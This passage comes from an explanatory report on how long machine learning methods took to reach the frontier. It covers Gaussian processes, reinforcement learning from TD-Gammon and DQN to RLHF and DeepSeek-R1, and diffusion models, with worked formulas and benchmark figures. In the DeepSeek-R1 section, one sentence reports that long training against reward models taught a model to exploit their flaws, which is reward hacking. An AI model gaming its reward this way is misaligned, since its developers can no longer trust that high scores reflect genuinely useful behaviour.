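Suppose a Gaussian process has one noiseless observation, with an output of 2. The observed input's kernel value with the new input is 0.8, and any input's kernel value with itself is 1. The forecast then has a mean of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6. If the new input has nothing in common with the observed one, the kernel value is 0 and the forecast returns to the prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The margin of error therefore widens where data are scarce, which ordinary neural networks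 do not guarantee.

Williams and Rasmussen tested Gaussian processes in 1996 on a simulated robot arm, predicting the hand's position from the joint angles. With 200 training examples, the method's error was 1.126, where 1.0 was the best possible, compared with 1.094 and 1.146 for two Bayesian neural networks. On five real datasets of 80 to 256 examples, Gaussian processes ranked behind a fully Bayesian neural network and ahead of three other methods, although they had not yet checked whether the ranking was statistically reliable.

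As with backpropagation, one could argue for an earlier start date. Neal pointed out that specialists in spatial statistics had long used essentially the same model, called kriging, to estimate quantities between measured locations. Their problems had only two or three input dimensions, while Williams and Rasmussen used up to sixteen and fitted the kernel to the data, so 1996 is a fair start for the machine learning version. An earlier date would make the wait longer than the thirty years counted here.

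They also noted that inverting the table K by the standard method takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of training examples, and this would later limit the method. They considered a few hundred examples feasible on the workstations of the day and expected larger problems to need approximations.

### What ImageNet would have cost

A kernel matrix for the 1.28 million training images of the ImageNet contest has a row and a column for each image, or 1.64 trillion entries. At eight bytes each, the entries take up about 13 terabytes, roughly two thousand times the six gigabytes of combined memory on the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet.

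Memory was a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Solving a system of this kind exactly takes about n³/6 multiplications, or 3.5 × 10¹⁷ for ImageNet. Training AlexNet took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷, if the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. The amount of arithmetic in the exact kernel calculation was therefore not unreasonable for 2012, provided that someone could store the table or keep recomputing it. But both memory and arithmetic grow much faster than the dataset. For the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images, the table needs 1,800 terabytes and the solution takes about 1,600 times as much arithmetic, while a neural network that makes the same number of passes through the data needs only about twelve times as much.

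Support vector machines could avoid the full kernel table by training in chunks, or by dropping the kernel and fitting a linear boundary to a long list of features computed for each image. The winners of the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 used the second method with hand-designed features, so support vector machines could handle a million images. They still lost to AlexNet in 2012, which suggests that computational limits were not the whole explanation.

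### Attempts to make Gaussian processes cheaper

Gaussian processes needed the table more, because their error margins depend on it. The oldest remedy summarises the data with a small number m of representative inputs, called inducing points, and assumes that the training data affect predictions for new inputs only through these points. Computing time falls from n³ to about nm². With 1.28 million examples and 1,000 inducing points, the time falls more than a million-fold and the main table shrinks to 10 gigabytes. A thousand points can describe a smooth surface well but blur one with many small features.

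Even when time grows only as nm², each adjustment to the model requires a pass through all the data. In *Gaussian Processes for Big Data*, Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence (2013) used a stochastic variational approach, which gave the unknown outputs at the inducing points their own probability distribution and adjusted it by gradient steps on small random batches. Each step's time depends on m and the batch size but not on n, so a Gaussian process could train in much the same way as a neural network. They demonstrated the approach on 700,000 flight-delay records.

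Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, removed the approximation. Their method starts with a guess at the solution and improves it by repeatedly multiplying the table by a list of numbers, which avoids inverting the table. It computes each block of entries when needed and then discards it, so it never stores the whole table. Each multiplication takes time proportional to n², and graphics cards are very good at this kind of work. With eight cards, they trained on more than a million examples in under two hours. Exact methods had previously been limited to around ten thousand. So Koch and Peterson's observation that the rivals of neural networks could not exploit graphics cards was true in 2012, but it is not true of kernels in general.

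The exact version predicted much better than the approximations, so the approximations had been reducing accuracy. But the comparisons were with other Gaussian processes, on tables of measurements. Gaussian processes could now handle a million examples, but they still did not become competitive at recognising photographs or modelling language.

### Fixed features

Cortes and Vapnik described the mapping from inputs to features as "chosen a priori". Training sets how much weight each stored example gets but does not change what counts as similar. Two photographs of the same cat can have very different pixel values if one is shifted to the left, and a kernel that compares pixels will give them a low similarity score. A network with several layers can learn to respond to ears and whiskers wherever they appear.

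The physicist David MacKay, whose Bayesian network was one of the rivals in the robot-arm test, raised this worry in his 1998 introduction to Gaussian processes. Neal had shown that many Bayesian neural networks become Gaussian processes as they grow infinitely large, which seemed to make the networks unnecessary. MacKay asked whether something had been lost, because researchers had wanted neural networks to discover features and a Gaussian process only smooths its data.

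In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed that when an extremely wide network trains under certain conditions, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. The kernel value for two examples is the dot product of their gradients, which list how much the network's output would change with each weight. Researchers could therefore test the effect of learning features directly, by comparing a network that learns them with a kernel version of the same design that does not.

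Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, tested the kernel of an infinitely wide network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. The kernel classified 77% correctly, ten points better than earlier pure kernel methods and about six points worse than an ordinary trained network of the same design. They trained that network without some common aids, so the usual gap was larger. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, expanded the training set twenty-fold with altered copies of the images and reached 91.2%. Trained networks had been above 95% since about 2016.

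A kernel with a good network design built into it reaches most of a convolutional network's accuracy on small photographs, so much of that accuracy comes from the network's structure rather than from what it learns. The kernel needed enormous computation, though, and still trailed networks that were several years old. However, Arora, Du and colleagues (2020) reported that the kernel beat a standard deep network by one to three points on CIFAR-10 training sets of a few hundred images or fewer. A network needs enough examples to learn useful features, and a good fixed kernel can do better until it has them.

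### Kernels that learn features

Kernels can learn some features. Williams and Rasmussen gave each input its own adjustable scale, so that the kernel could ignore inputs that did not matter. When they added irrelevant inputs to the robot-arm test, the scales for these fell to about two millionths in one fitted model, compared with 0.24 for the useful ones.

The recursive feature machine extends this to combinations of inputs. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) described it in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. The program fits an ordinary kernel method and measures how steeply the fitted function f rises or falls in each direction, averaged over the training examples:

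M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

It then uses M to stretch distances in the directions that matter, fits the kernel method again and repeats. A 2025 successor, xRFM, first splits the data into smaller groups so that no kernel table becomes too large. Its developers compared it with 31 other methods and reported that it performed best across 100 regression datasets. Each dataset is a table of numbers with a column to predict, and neural networks have never dominated this kind of data as they have images and text.

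Another approach, deep kernel learning, passes the inputs through a neural network and applies a Gaussian process to the output. This works on photographs, but the network learns the features, so a success is only weak evidence for Gaussian processes as a separate paradigm.

### A lost lead and a lead that never came

This report counts support vector machines as a completed case, with a three-year wait to reach the frontier, even though they later fell behind. Their history shows that a method can get there quickly when the mathematics is ready and the tests are small, but that early success on small tests is weak evidence of success on larger ones. A 1996 forecast based on the digit results would have been right about the next decade but wrong about the one after.

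This report counts Gaussian processes as starting in 1996, and they have not yet reached the frontier. They did well on their first tests, but one of these used 200 examples of a simulated robot arm, which was not a central test of the field.

Gaussian processes became standard where data are expensive and the uncertainty of a forecast matters. The main example in machine learning is Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings for something when each trial is slow or expensive. A Gaussian process learns from the trials so far and forecasts the result of each untried setting. Suppose one setting has a forecast of 70 give or take 1 and another 68 give or take 5. A common rule adds twice the margin of error to each forecast, which gives 72 and 78, so the next trial goes to the second setting because its result could be higher. With 200 trials, the n³/6 formula gives about 1.3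 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

Meta's open-source platform Ax runs experiments this way, usually with a Gaussian process as the forecasting model (Olson, Santorella and colleagues, 2025, *Ax*). Meta uses it for jobs that include tuning its own machine learning systems. Many of the systems that engineers tune like this are neural networks.

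## How reinforcement learning reached the frontier by joining other systems

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding good results instead of giving it the correct answer for every example. On its own, it took 23 years to reach the frontier, from a backgammon program in 1992 to a system that played Atari video games in 2015. When researchers applied it to language models already trained on large amounts of text, it took about three years. Scientist AI could also be a new system or an addition to an existing one, so the reason for this difference matters for estimating how long it might take.

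### Learning from rewards

A reinforcement learning program, usually called an agent, observes its situation (the state), chooses an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. The reward may come long after the actions that earned it. For example, a backgammon player learns who won only at the end of the game, and must then work out which of several dozen moves decided the result.

Q-learning is a standard way of doing this. For each action a in each state s, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. After every action, the program corrects its estimate:

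Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is called the target.

Suppose a robot has to move from A to B and then from B to a charger, where it receives a reward of 1. The estimated values of moving on from A and from B both start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trip, A's estimate stays at 0 because B's is still 0. B's estimate then rises to 0.5 when the robot reaches the charger. On the second trip, A's estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 and B's to 0.75. After many trips, B's estimate approaches 1 and A's approaches 0.9, so the estimate for moving on from A comes to reflect the later reward.

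A program can store these estimates in a table if there are only a few states. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, so the program needs a function that can estimate the value of positions that did not come up in training. That function can be a neural network or a weighted sum of hand-designed features, which is called a linear method.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM chose a neural network. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a program that learned by playing against itself. Its network took in a board position and estimated the chances of each outcome. On every turn, the program scored all the legal moves for whichever side was playing and chose the best. It then adjusted the weights w:

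w ← w + α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the network's estimate at turn t, and ∇Yₖ lists how much the estimate at an earlier turn k would change with each weight. If the estimate rises from one turn to the next, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the formula raises it. λ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. With λ at 0.5, the current position gets the full correction, the one before it half and the one before that a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The method is closely related to Q-learning but estimates the value of positions instead of actions.

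TD-Gammon's network began with random weights and played so badly that a game could last thousands of turns. After 200,000 games, a version that saw only the number of pieces on each point of the board was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the network, TD-Gammon beat every previous program.

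It also played nearly as well as the best human players. It lost 13 points over 51 games against three of them in late 1991, 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and 1 point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. Forty games are too few to show which of two strong players is better in a game with so much luck. However, leading players also changed how they played several opening rolls after seeing the program's analysis.

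This report uses 1992 as the start date because Tesauro published the full account of TD-Gammon that year. Using his conference paper, *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, would move the date back by a year at most. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program also learned by playing itself, but TD-Gammon is the one a present-day researcher would recognise, because it was a neural network trained by gradient steps on games it played against itself.

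TD-Gammon also complicates the measurement. It was the best backgammon program almost immediately, so by that test the wait was close to zero. But backgammon was not a central test of machine learning, and in the years after 1992 success there did not carry over to other problems.

### What was special about backgammon

Other researchers soon tried the same approach on chess, Go and checkers, with less success. Many people concluded that it worked only in backgammon, according to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013).

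Tesauro had already identified several reasons why backgammon was unusually suitable. The dice push a self-taught player into a wide range of positions. In a game without chance, it can repeat a few kinds of game and learn a strategy that works only against itself. Backgammon pieces move only forwards unless an opponent hits them, so even random play eventually produces a winner and a reward. Small changes in position also tend to change the odds only slightly, whereas moving one pawn in chess can turn a win into a loss. Simple rules such as "avoid leaving single pieces exposed" are enough to beat a beginner, so the network had something easy to learn first. Tesauro expected equally simple rules to be much less useful in chess and Go.

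In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much of TD-Gammon's success came from the game itself. They used a similar network but no reinforcement learning or backpropagation. Their program added random noise to the weights, played the altered network against the original, and moved the weights 5% of the way towards the altered version if it won. After 100,000 rounds, the resulting player won 40% of its games against a moderately good program. They concluded that Tesauro's training method helped but was not essential. That conclusion is too strong for TD-Gammon's best versions, since Pollack and Blair's player was well below master level. Their experiment does show that even crude learning can make progress in backgammon, partly because a lucky roll can reverse the lead late in the game and let a weak player win sometimes.

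Q-learning with a neural network also had a mathematical problem. Its estimates could diverge, or grow without limit, because the network helps to set its own targets. Suppose position A leads to position B and B leads to the end of the game, with no reward anywhere, so both positions are worth 0. A very crude network has one weight w and gives A the value w and B the value 2w. With a γ of 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8w, which is always higher than the current estimate. If α is 0.1, each update for A multiplies w by 1.08, which moves both estimates further from 0. Starting from 1, w passes 10 after about 30 such updates.

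Most researchers therefore moved to linear methods, which had better guarantees. These depended on people to design good features, as support vector machines did in image recognition. Reinforcement learning on images or other raw data had to wait until someone could train large neural networks reliably.

### Experience replay and target networks

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, solved much of the stability problem with the deep Q-network, or DQN. The 2013 version learned to play seven Atari games from screen pixels. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three.

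It relied on experience replay. The program stores each experience (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a memory that holds the latest million, and trains on random samples from it. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order lets the current situation dominate what the network learns. An agent that favours moving left, for example, sees mostly the left of the screen and learns mostly about that. Random sampling mixes old and new situations. In the crude example, the trouble came from updating A repeatedly without updating B. When updates for A and B alternate, w falls by about a third with each pair and approaches the correct value of 0.

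*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, Nature, 2015) introduced the second fix, which uses a separate copy of the network, called the target network, to calculate the targets. The program holds this copy fixed for many updates and then replaces it with the current network. In the crude example, w would rise to 1.8 and stop until the next replacement. The copy would not prevent divergence in this example, but it slows the feedback between estimates and targets. In practice, the two techniques together made large networks stable enough to train. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that switching off experience replay made performance much worse.

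DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. DeepMind chose the settings by trial on five of the games and used the same ones for all 49. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, while DQN trained on the equivalent of 38 days of play. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of jumps before scoring any points, DQN did no better than random play.

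This report uses 2015 as the finish date because 49 games are a much broader test than seven. Using 2013 would shorten the wait by only two years. DQN's rivals on these games were mainly linear reinforcement learning methods, so one form of reinforcement learning beat another. Deep networks accounted for much of the difference.

Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay with a small neural network by 1993. Between then and 2013, researchers became able to train large convolutional networks on graphics cards. DeepMind cropped the Atari screens to squares because the software it used for this, which came from AlexNet, accepted only square images. Researchers had already applied linear reinforcement learning methods to Atari games, but the first success with a deep network came about a year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Most of the 23 years therefore overlaps with the wait for neural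 networks, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent cases would count the same delay twice.

### AlphaGo and the cost of playing games

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It combined reinforcement learning with imitation of human players and with search. A network first learned to predict strong human players' moves from records of their games. Reinforcement learning through self-play then improved this network and produced games from which a second network learned to judge positions. During a match, a search program used the networks to look ahead. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without human games, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate self-play games.

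OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, which beat the reigning world champions in 2019, trained for ten months. OpenAI estimated the computation at roughly 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day. TD-Gammon, by comparison, ran on a single IBM workstation, according to Tech Monitor.

These systems did not make reinforcement learning central to general AI. Each one learned a single game at a time, and DQN used a newly trained network for every Atari game. Learning one game did little to help a network with anything else. The method also needed a clear score and a fast simulator in which an agent could fail millions of times. Tesauro pointed out in 1995 that his program could play unlimited games of backgammon, whereas a program trading on financial markets would have only a fixed amount of historical data. Most useful work, such as answering a question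 or summarising a report, has neither a simulator nor a clear score.

### Rewards from human judgement

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, found a way to train agents by reinforcement learning without a score. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's rewards. The researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games.

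Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. GPT-2 had already learned to continue text, so it started with grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of general knowledge. For each prompt, people chose the best of four continuations. Reinforcement learning then raised the probability of text that the reward model scored highly. Training on that score alone can produce nonsense that happens to please the reward model, so they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

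R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for text y after prompt x, π is the probability that the tuned model produces y, and ρ is the probability that the original model does. If β is 0.1 and tuning has made a passage 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. The passage has to score at least that much higher to justify the change.

With only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's style to the original's 86% of the time. For summarization, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article after 60,000 comparisons. People liked these summaries better than ones written by humans, but no better than the first three sentences of the article. The second clock starts in 2019 because the method worked, though the method had not yet beaten a trivial baseline on a useful task.

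### InstructGPT

Three years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported the result that changed how companies build language models. The work began with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that was good at continuing text but often did not do what users asked. Given a question, GPT-3 might produce a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the web.

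OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

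People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The full-size InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of good answers. Some of these gains came from imitating the contractors' answers. But InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a model that had learned only by imitation, so reinforcement learning also made a large contribution.

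The evidence is weaker than AlexNet's win in a public contest, because OpenAI's own contractors judged the answers, on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The test measured how helpful people found the answers, and the models still made up facts. Reinforcement learning at first lowered scores on some standard language tests, until Ouyang and colleagues mixed in more training on ordinary text. But customers wanted language models that followed instructions, and GPT-3 was among the strongest models available, so 2022 is a reasonable finish date.

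### Rewards from correct answers

Human preferences are a poor guide for hard mathematics, because a persuasive wrong answer can look better than a correct one. But many mathematics problems have a single answer that a program can check, which gives reinforcement learning a clear score, as games did.

For o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI published few details of the training, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

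The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a clearer account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had learned only from text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked solutions written by people. The model tried each problem 16 times. A program gave a reward for a correct answer and another for using the right format, and the training compared each attempt with the others in its group:

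Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A correct attempt then has an A of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

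The score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, and to 86.7% when the model answered each problem 16 times and the researchers took the most common answer. This is better evidence than the o1 figures because it compares the same model before and after training. As training went on, the model also wrote much longer solutions and began to go back and check earlier steps.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution and was weak at tasks such as writing. The released model, R1, therefore alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on selected examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, explains that the first round of reinforcement learning used only automatic checks, and the second added reward models based on preferences once the model's reasoning skills were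 established. DeepSeek's researchers had found that long training against such reward models could teach the model to exploit flaws in them, a problem known as reward hacking.

In 2026, developers of leading models generally train them on text first, then use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, coding, tool use and instruction following. Reinforcement learning has become a standard part of frontier AI without replacing the initial training on text.

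### Why the second wait was shorter

The length of the second wait depends on which dates one accepts, but every reasonable choice is far below 23 years.

| Clock | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own | 1992, TD-Gammon | 2015, DQN | 23 |
| Added to a language model | 2019, GPT-2 | 2022, InstructGPT | 3 |
| Added to a language model, stricter finish | 2019, GPT-2 | 2024, o1 | 5 |
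| Human preferences, earlier start | 2017, robots and Atari | 2022, InstructGPT | 5 |

The most likely explanation is that pretraining gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce, since rewards can strengthen only behaviour that an agent already produces now and then. The dice in backgammon let even a bad player win sometimes, while the agent that never scored in Montezuma's Revenge had nothing to learn from. DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. If a model solves a problem at that rate, 16 attempts include at least one success about 93% of the time. A program that guessed at random among the thousand possible answers would succeed at least once in fewer than 2% of such groups, and a network with random weights would not produce a readable answer.

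Spending is the main rival explanation, and the computation used for InstructGPT counts against a simple version of it. Reinforcement learning on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's Dota 2 system took about 13 times as much as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning and could play only Dota 2. OpenAI produced both systems within three years using the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so neither money nor better algorithms can easily account for the difference. However, adding reinforcement learning to InstructGPT took so little computation because GPT-3 had already been trained. With GPT-3's training included, InstructGPT took nearly five times as much computation as the Dota 2 system.

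Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation. By 2019, reinforcement learning had fast hardware, well-tested software and 27 years of research since TD-Gammon. Combining two mature methods took three years, and a method that was itself new would probably take longer. The two periods also end with different kinds of test, and pleasing human raters may be easier than beating every earlier method on dozens of video games.

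Joining another system does not guarantee quick progress either. TD-Gammon combined reinforcement learning with a neural network in 1992, but the combination took 23 years to reach the frontier because the networks of the time were small and were trained from scratch. Deep kernel learning combined Gaussian processes with neural networks, but this did not make Gaussian processes a leading method. The other system has to be strong already, and the added method has to supply something it lacks. Language models were good at imitating text, but their training did not target correct or useful answers until reinforcement learning was added.

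Bengio's group does not want to train Scientist AI by reinforcement learning, but the guardrail version would be added to a strong language model in a similar way. It would provide calibrated estimates of harm, which ordinary language models do not reliably produce. The three-year figure is relevant to that version only if the Bayesian training method is already mature when the work begins, as reinforcement learning was in 2019.

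## Why diffusion models needed only six years

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Researchers first demonstrated one in 2015. In 2021, two researchers at OpenAI used one to beat generative adversarial networks, then the leading image generators, on ImageNet. This took six years, compared with 26 for neural networks, and little happened in the first four. Researchers have also applied diffusion to text since 2021 but have not yet matched the best language models.

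### Adding noise and taking it away

During training, the program spoils images on purpose. It takes an image from the training set, scales the pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, and mixes in random noise drawn from a bell curve. The amount of noise depends on a step number t, which runs from 1 (almost no noise) to 1,000 (almost nothing else). Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version on which most later work builds. The noisy value of a pixel is

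xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original value, ε is the random draw, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. With their settings, √ᾱₜ is about 0.28 at step 500, so a pixel keeps 28% of its original value and the noise is multiplied by 0.96.

A neural network then receives the noisy image and the step number, and has to work out what noise the program added. Its guess is written ε_θ. The simplified training loss is the squared gap between the true noise and the guess, averaged over images, steps and random draws:

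L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the sampled noise is −1, its noisy value at step 500 is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × (−1) = −0.82. If the network predicts noise of −0.9, the squared error for that pixel is 0.01, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

To make a new image, the program fills a grid with pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000:

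xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) + σₜz

Here βₜ is the noise variance for step t, αₜ is 1 − βₜ, and σₜz is a little fresh noise, which the program leaves out at the last step. At step 500, βₜ is about 0.01, so the program subtracts only about 1% of the noise the network predicts, then runs the network again.

Removing all the noise at once would work badly. In the example, a network that guessed the noise as −0.9 instead of −1 would put the original pixel at about 0.16 instead of 0.5, because dividing by 0.28 magnifies the mistake. With small steps, each guess only has to be roughly right, because later guesses can correct it. But generating one image then takes a thousand runs of the network.

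A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes an image in a single run. Its generator is trained against a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones, so each network's target keeps changing. Training can collapse unless researchers choose the settings carefully, and the generator often produces a narrow range of images. A diffusion model has a fixed target, the noise that the program added to the training images, so training is an ordinary prediction problem.

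### From coloured blobs to ImageNet

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) used an idea from statistical physics, gradually destroying structure. The researchers tested it on a two-dimensional spiral, MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and a few other small datasets. They scored models by log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes images it has not seen. On MNIST the diffusion model scored 317 bits, slightly behind a GAN at 325. It set a record on artificial pictures of overlapping leaves, a minor benchmark.

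The early pictures from diffusion models were poor. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that he had to squint to see a truck in one of the first coloured blobs, but he was excited because it had more structure than anything he had produced before.

Since 2017, researchers have mostly compared image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They pass real and generated images through a trained classifier, describe the classifier's internal features for each set by their averages and spreads, and measure how far apart the two descriptions are. For a single feature, the formula reduces to

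FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID (lower is better) is 0 + 1 = 1. The averages match, so the 1 comes entirely from the generated images varying less than the real ones.

Song and Ermon revived the method from a different starting point in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019). They trained a network to estimate, for any grid of pixels, the direction in which images become more probable. Following those directions from a random grid should lead to a realistic image. But realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible grids, so a network trained only on them learns almost nothing about the random grids where sampling starts. Song and Ermon fixed this by adding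 noise to the training images at several strengths, which spreads the images over the whole space, and then sampling from the strongest noise level to the weakest. Their FID on CIFAR-10 was 25.32, worse than a GAN's 21.7.

A year later, Ho and colleagues showed that predicting the noise in a diffusion model is equivalent to estimating Song and Ermon's directions, and reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10. The best GAN that did not use image labels had almost the same score, 3.26, and one that did had 2.67. Diffusion still trailed GANs on larger and more varied photographs.

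Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, suspected two reasons. Researchers had spent years refining the networks inside GANs, and GANs could give up variety in exchange for more convincing individual images. They therefore improved the network, borrowing some of its building blocks from BigGAN, a leading GAN, and gave diffusion a similar trade-off, called classifier guidance. A separate classifier estimates how likely the half-finished picture is to show the requested object, such as a corgi, and its gradient shifts the noise guess:

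new guess = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(corgi | xₜ)

The scale s sets how strongly the classifier guides sampling. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, their model had an FID of 10.94 without guidance and 4.59 with it, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN on that test.

| Year | Work | Test | Diffusion FID | GAN FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Song and Ermon | CIFAR-10 | 25.32 | 21.7 |
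| 2020 | Ho and colleagues | CIFAR-10, no labels | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| 2021 | Dhariwal and Nichol | ImageNet, 256 pixels | 4.59 | 6.95 |

Even without guidance, the improved network beat the best GANs on photographs of bedrooms, horses and cats. Dhariwal and Nichol judged individual images from the guided model and BigGAN-deep to be of similar quality, and the clearest difference was variety. By their measure, the guided model's output covered 52% of the real images and BigGAN-deep's covered 28%. GANs were still faster, since the winning model ran its network 250 times per image. A version with 25 runs scored 5.44, which was also better than BigGAN-deep.

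The finish date is 2021 because GANs still led on ImageNet until then. Accepting the near-tie on CIFAR-10 instead would move the finish a year earlier. The start date is 2015 because the system from that year already had the two parts that a researcher today would recognise: a fixed process that adds noise and a learned process that removes it. Starting from 2019 would cut the wait to two years.

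### Public image generators

Diffusion models needed a lot of computation for both training and sampling because they ran a network hundreds of times on every pixel. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) described a way to reduce this computation by compressing the images first. An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress and restore images, reduces each picture to a much smaller grid. The diffusion model works only on that grid, and the autoencoder's second network turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion uses this design to reduce a 512-by-512-pixel colour image from about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000. The paper also added cross-attention layers, which let each part of the picture use information from the words of a written prompt.

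In 2022 OpenAI released DALL·E 2, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with weights that anyone could download. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) traces both, along with Google's Imagen, to the 2015 idea. Widespread public use came only a year after the ImageNet result, so for images the timeline differs little whether we measure to the first win or to dominance.

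### What was new and what was borrowed

The training objective was the main novelty, and Ho and colleagues measured its effect by changing it while keeping the network the same.

| What the network predicts | Loss | FID on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly cleaner image, with learned variance | Full | 23.69 |
| Slightly cleaner image, with fixed variance | Full | 13.22 |
| Noise, with fixed variance | Full | 13.51 |
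| Noise, with fixed variance | Simplified | 3.17 |

The top row is the closest to the 2015 recipe. The full loss comes from probability theory and gives each step its own weight. With Ho and colleagues' settings, an error at step 2 counts about fifty times as much as the same error at step 500, so much of the training goes into removing barely visible noise. The simplified loss drops the weights, which shifts training toward the noisier steps, where denoising is harder. With this loss, their model scored slightly worse on log-likelihood, the measure used in 2015, but far better on FID.

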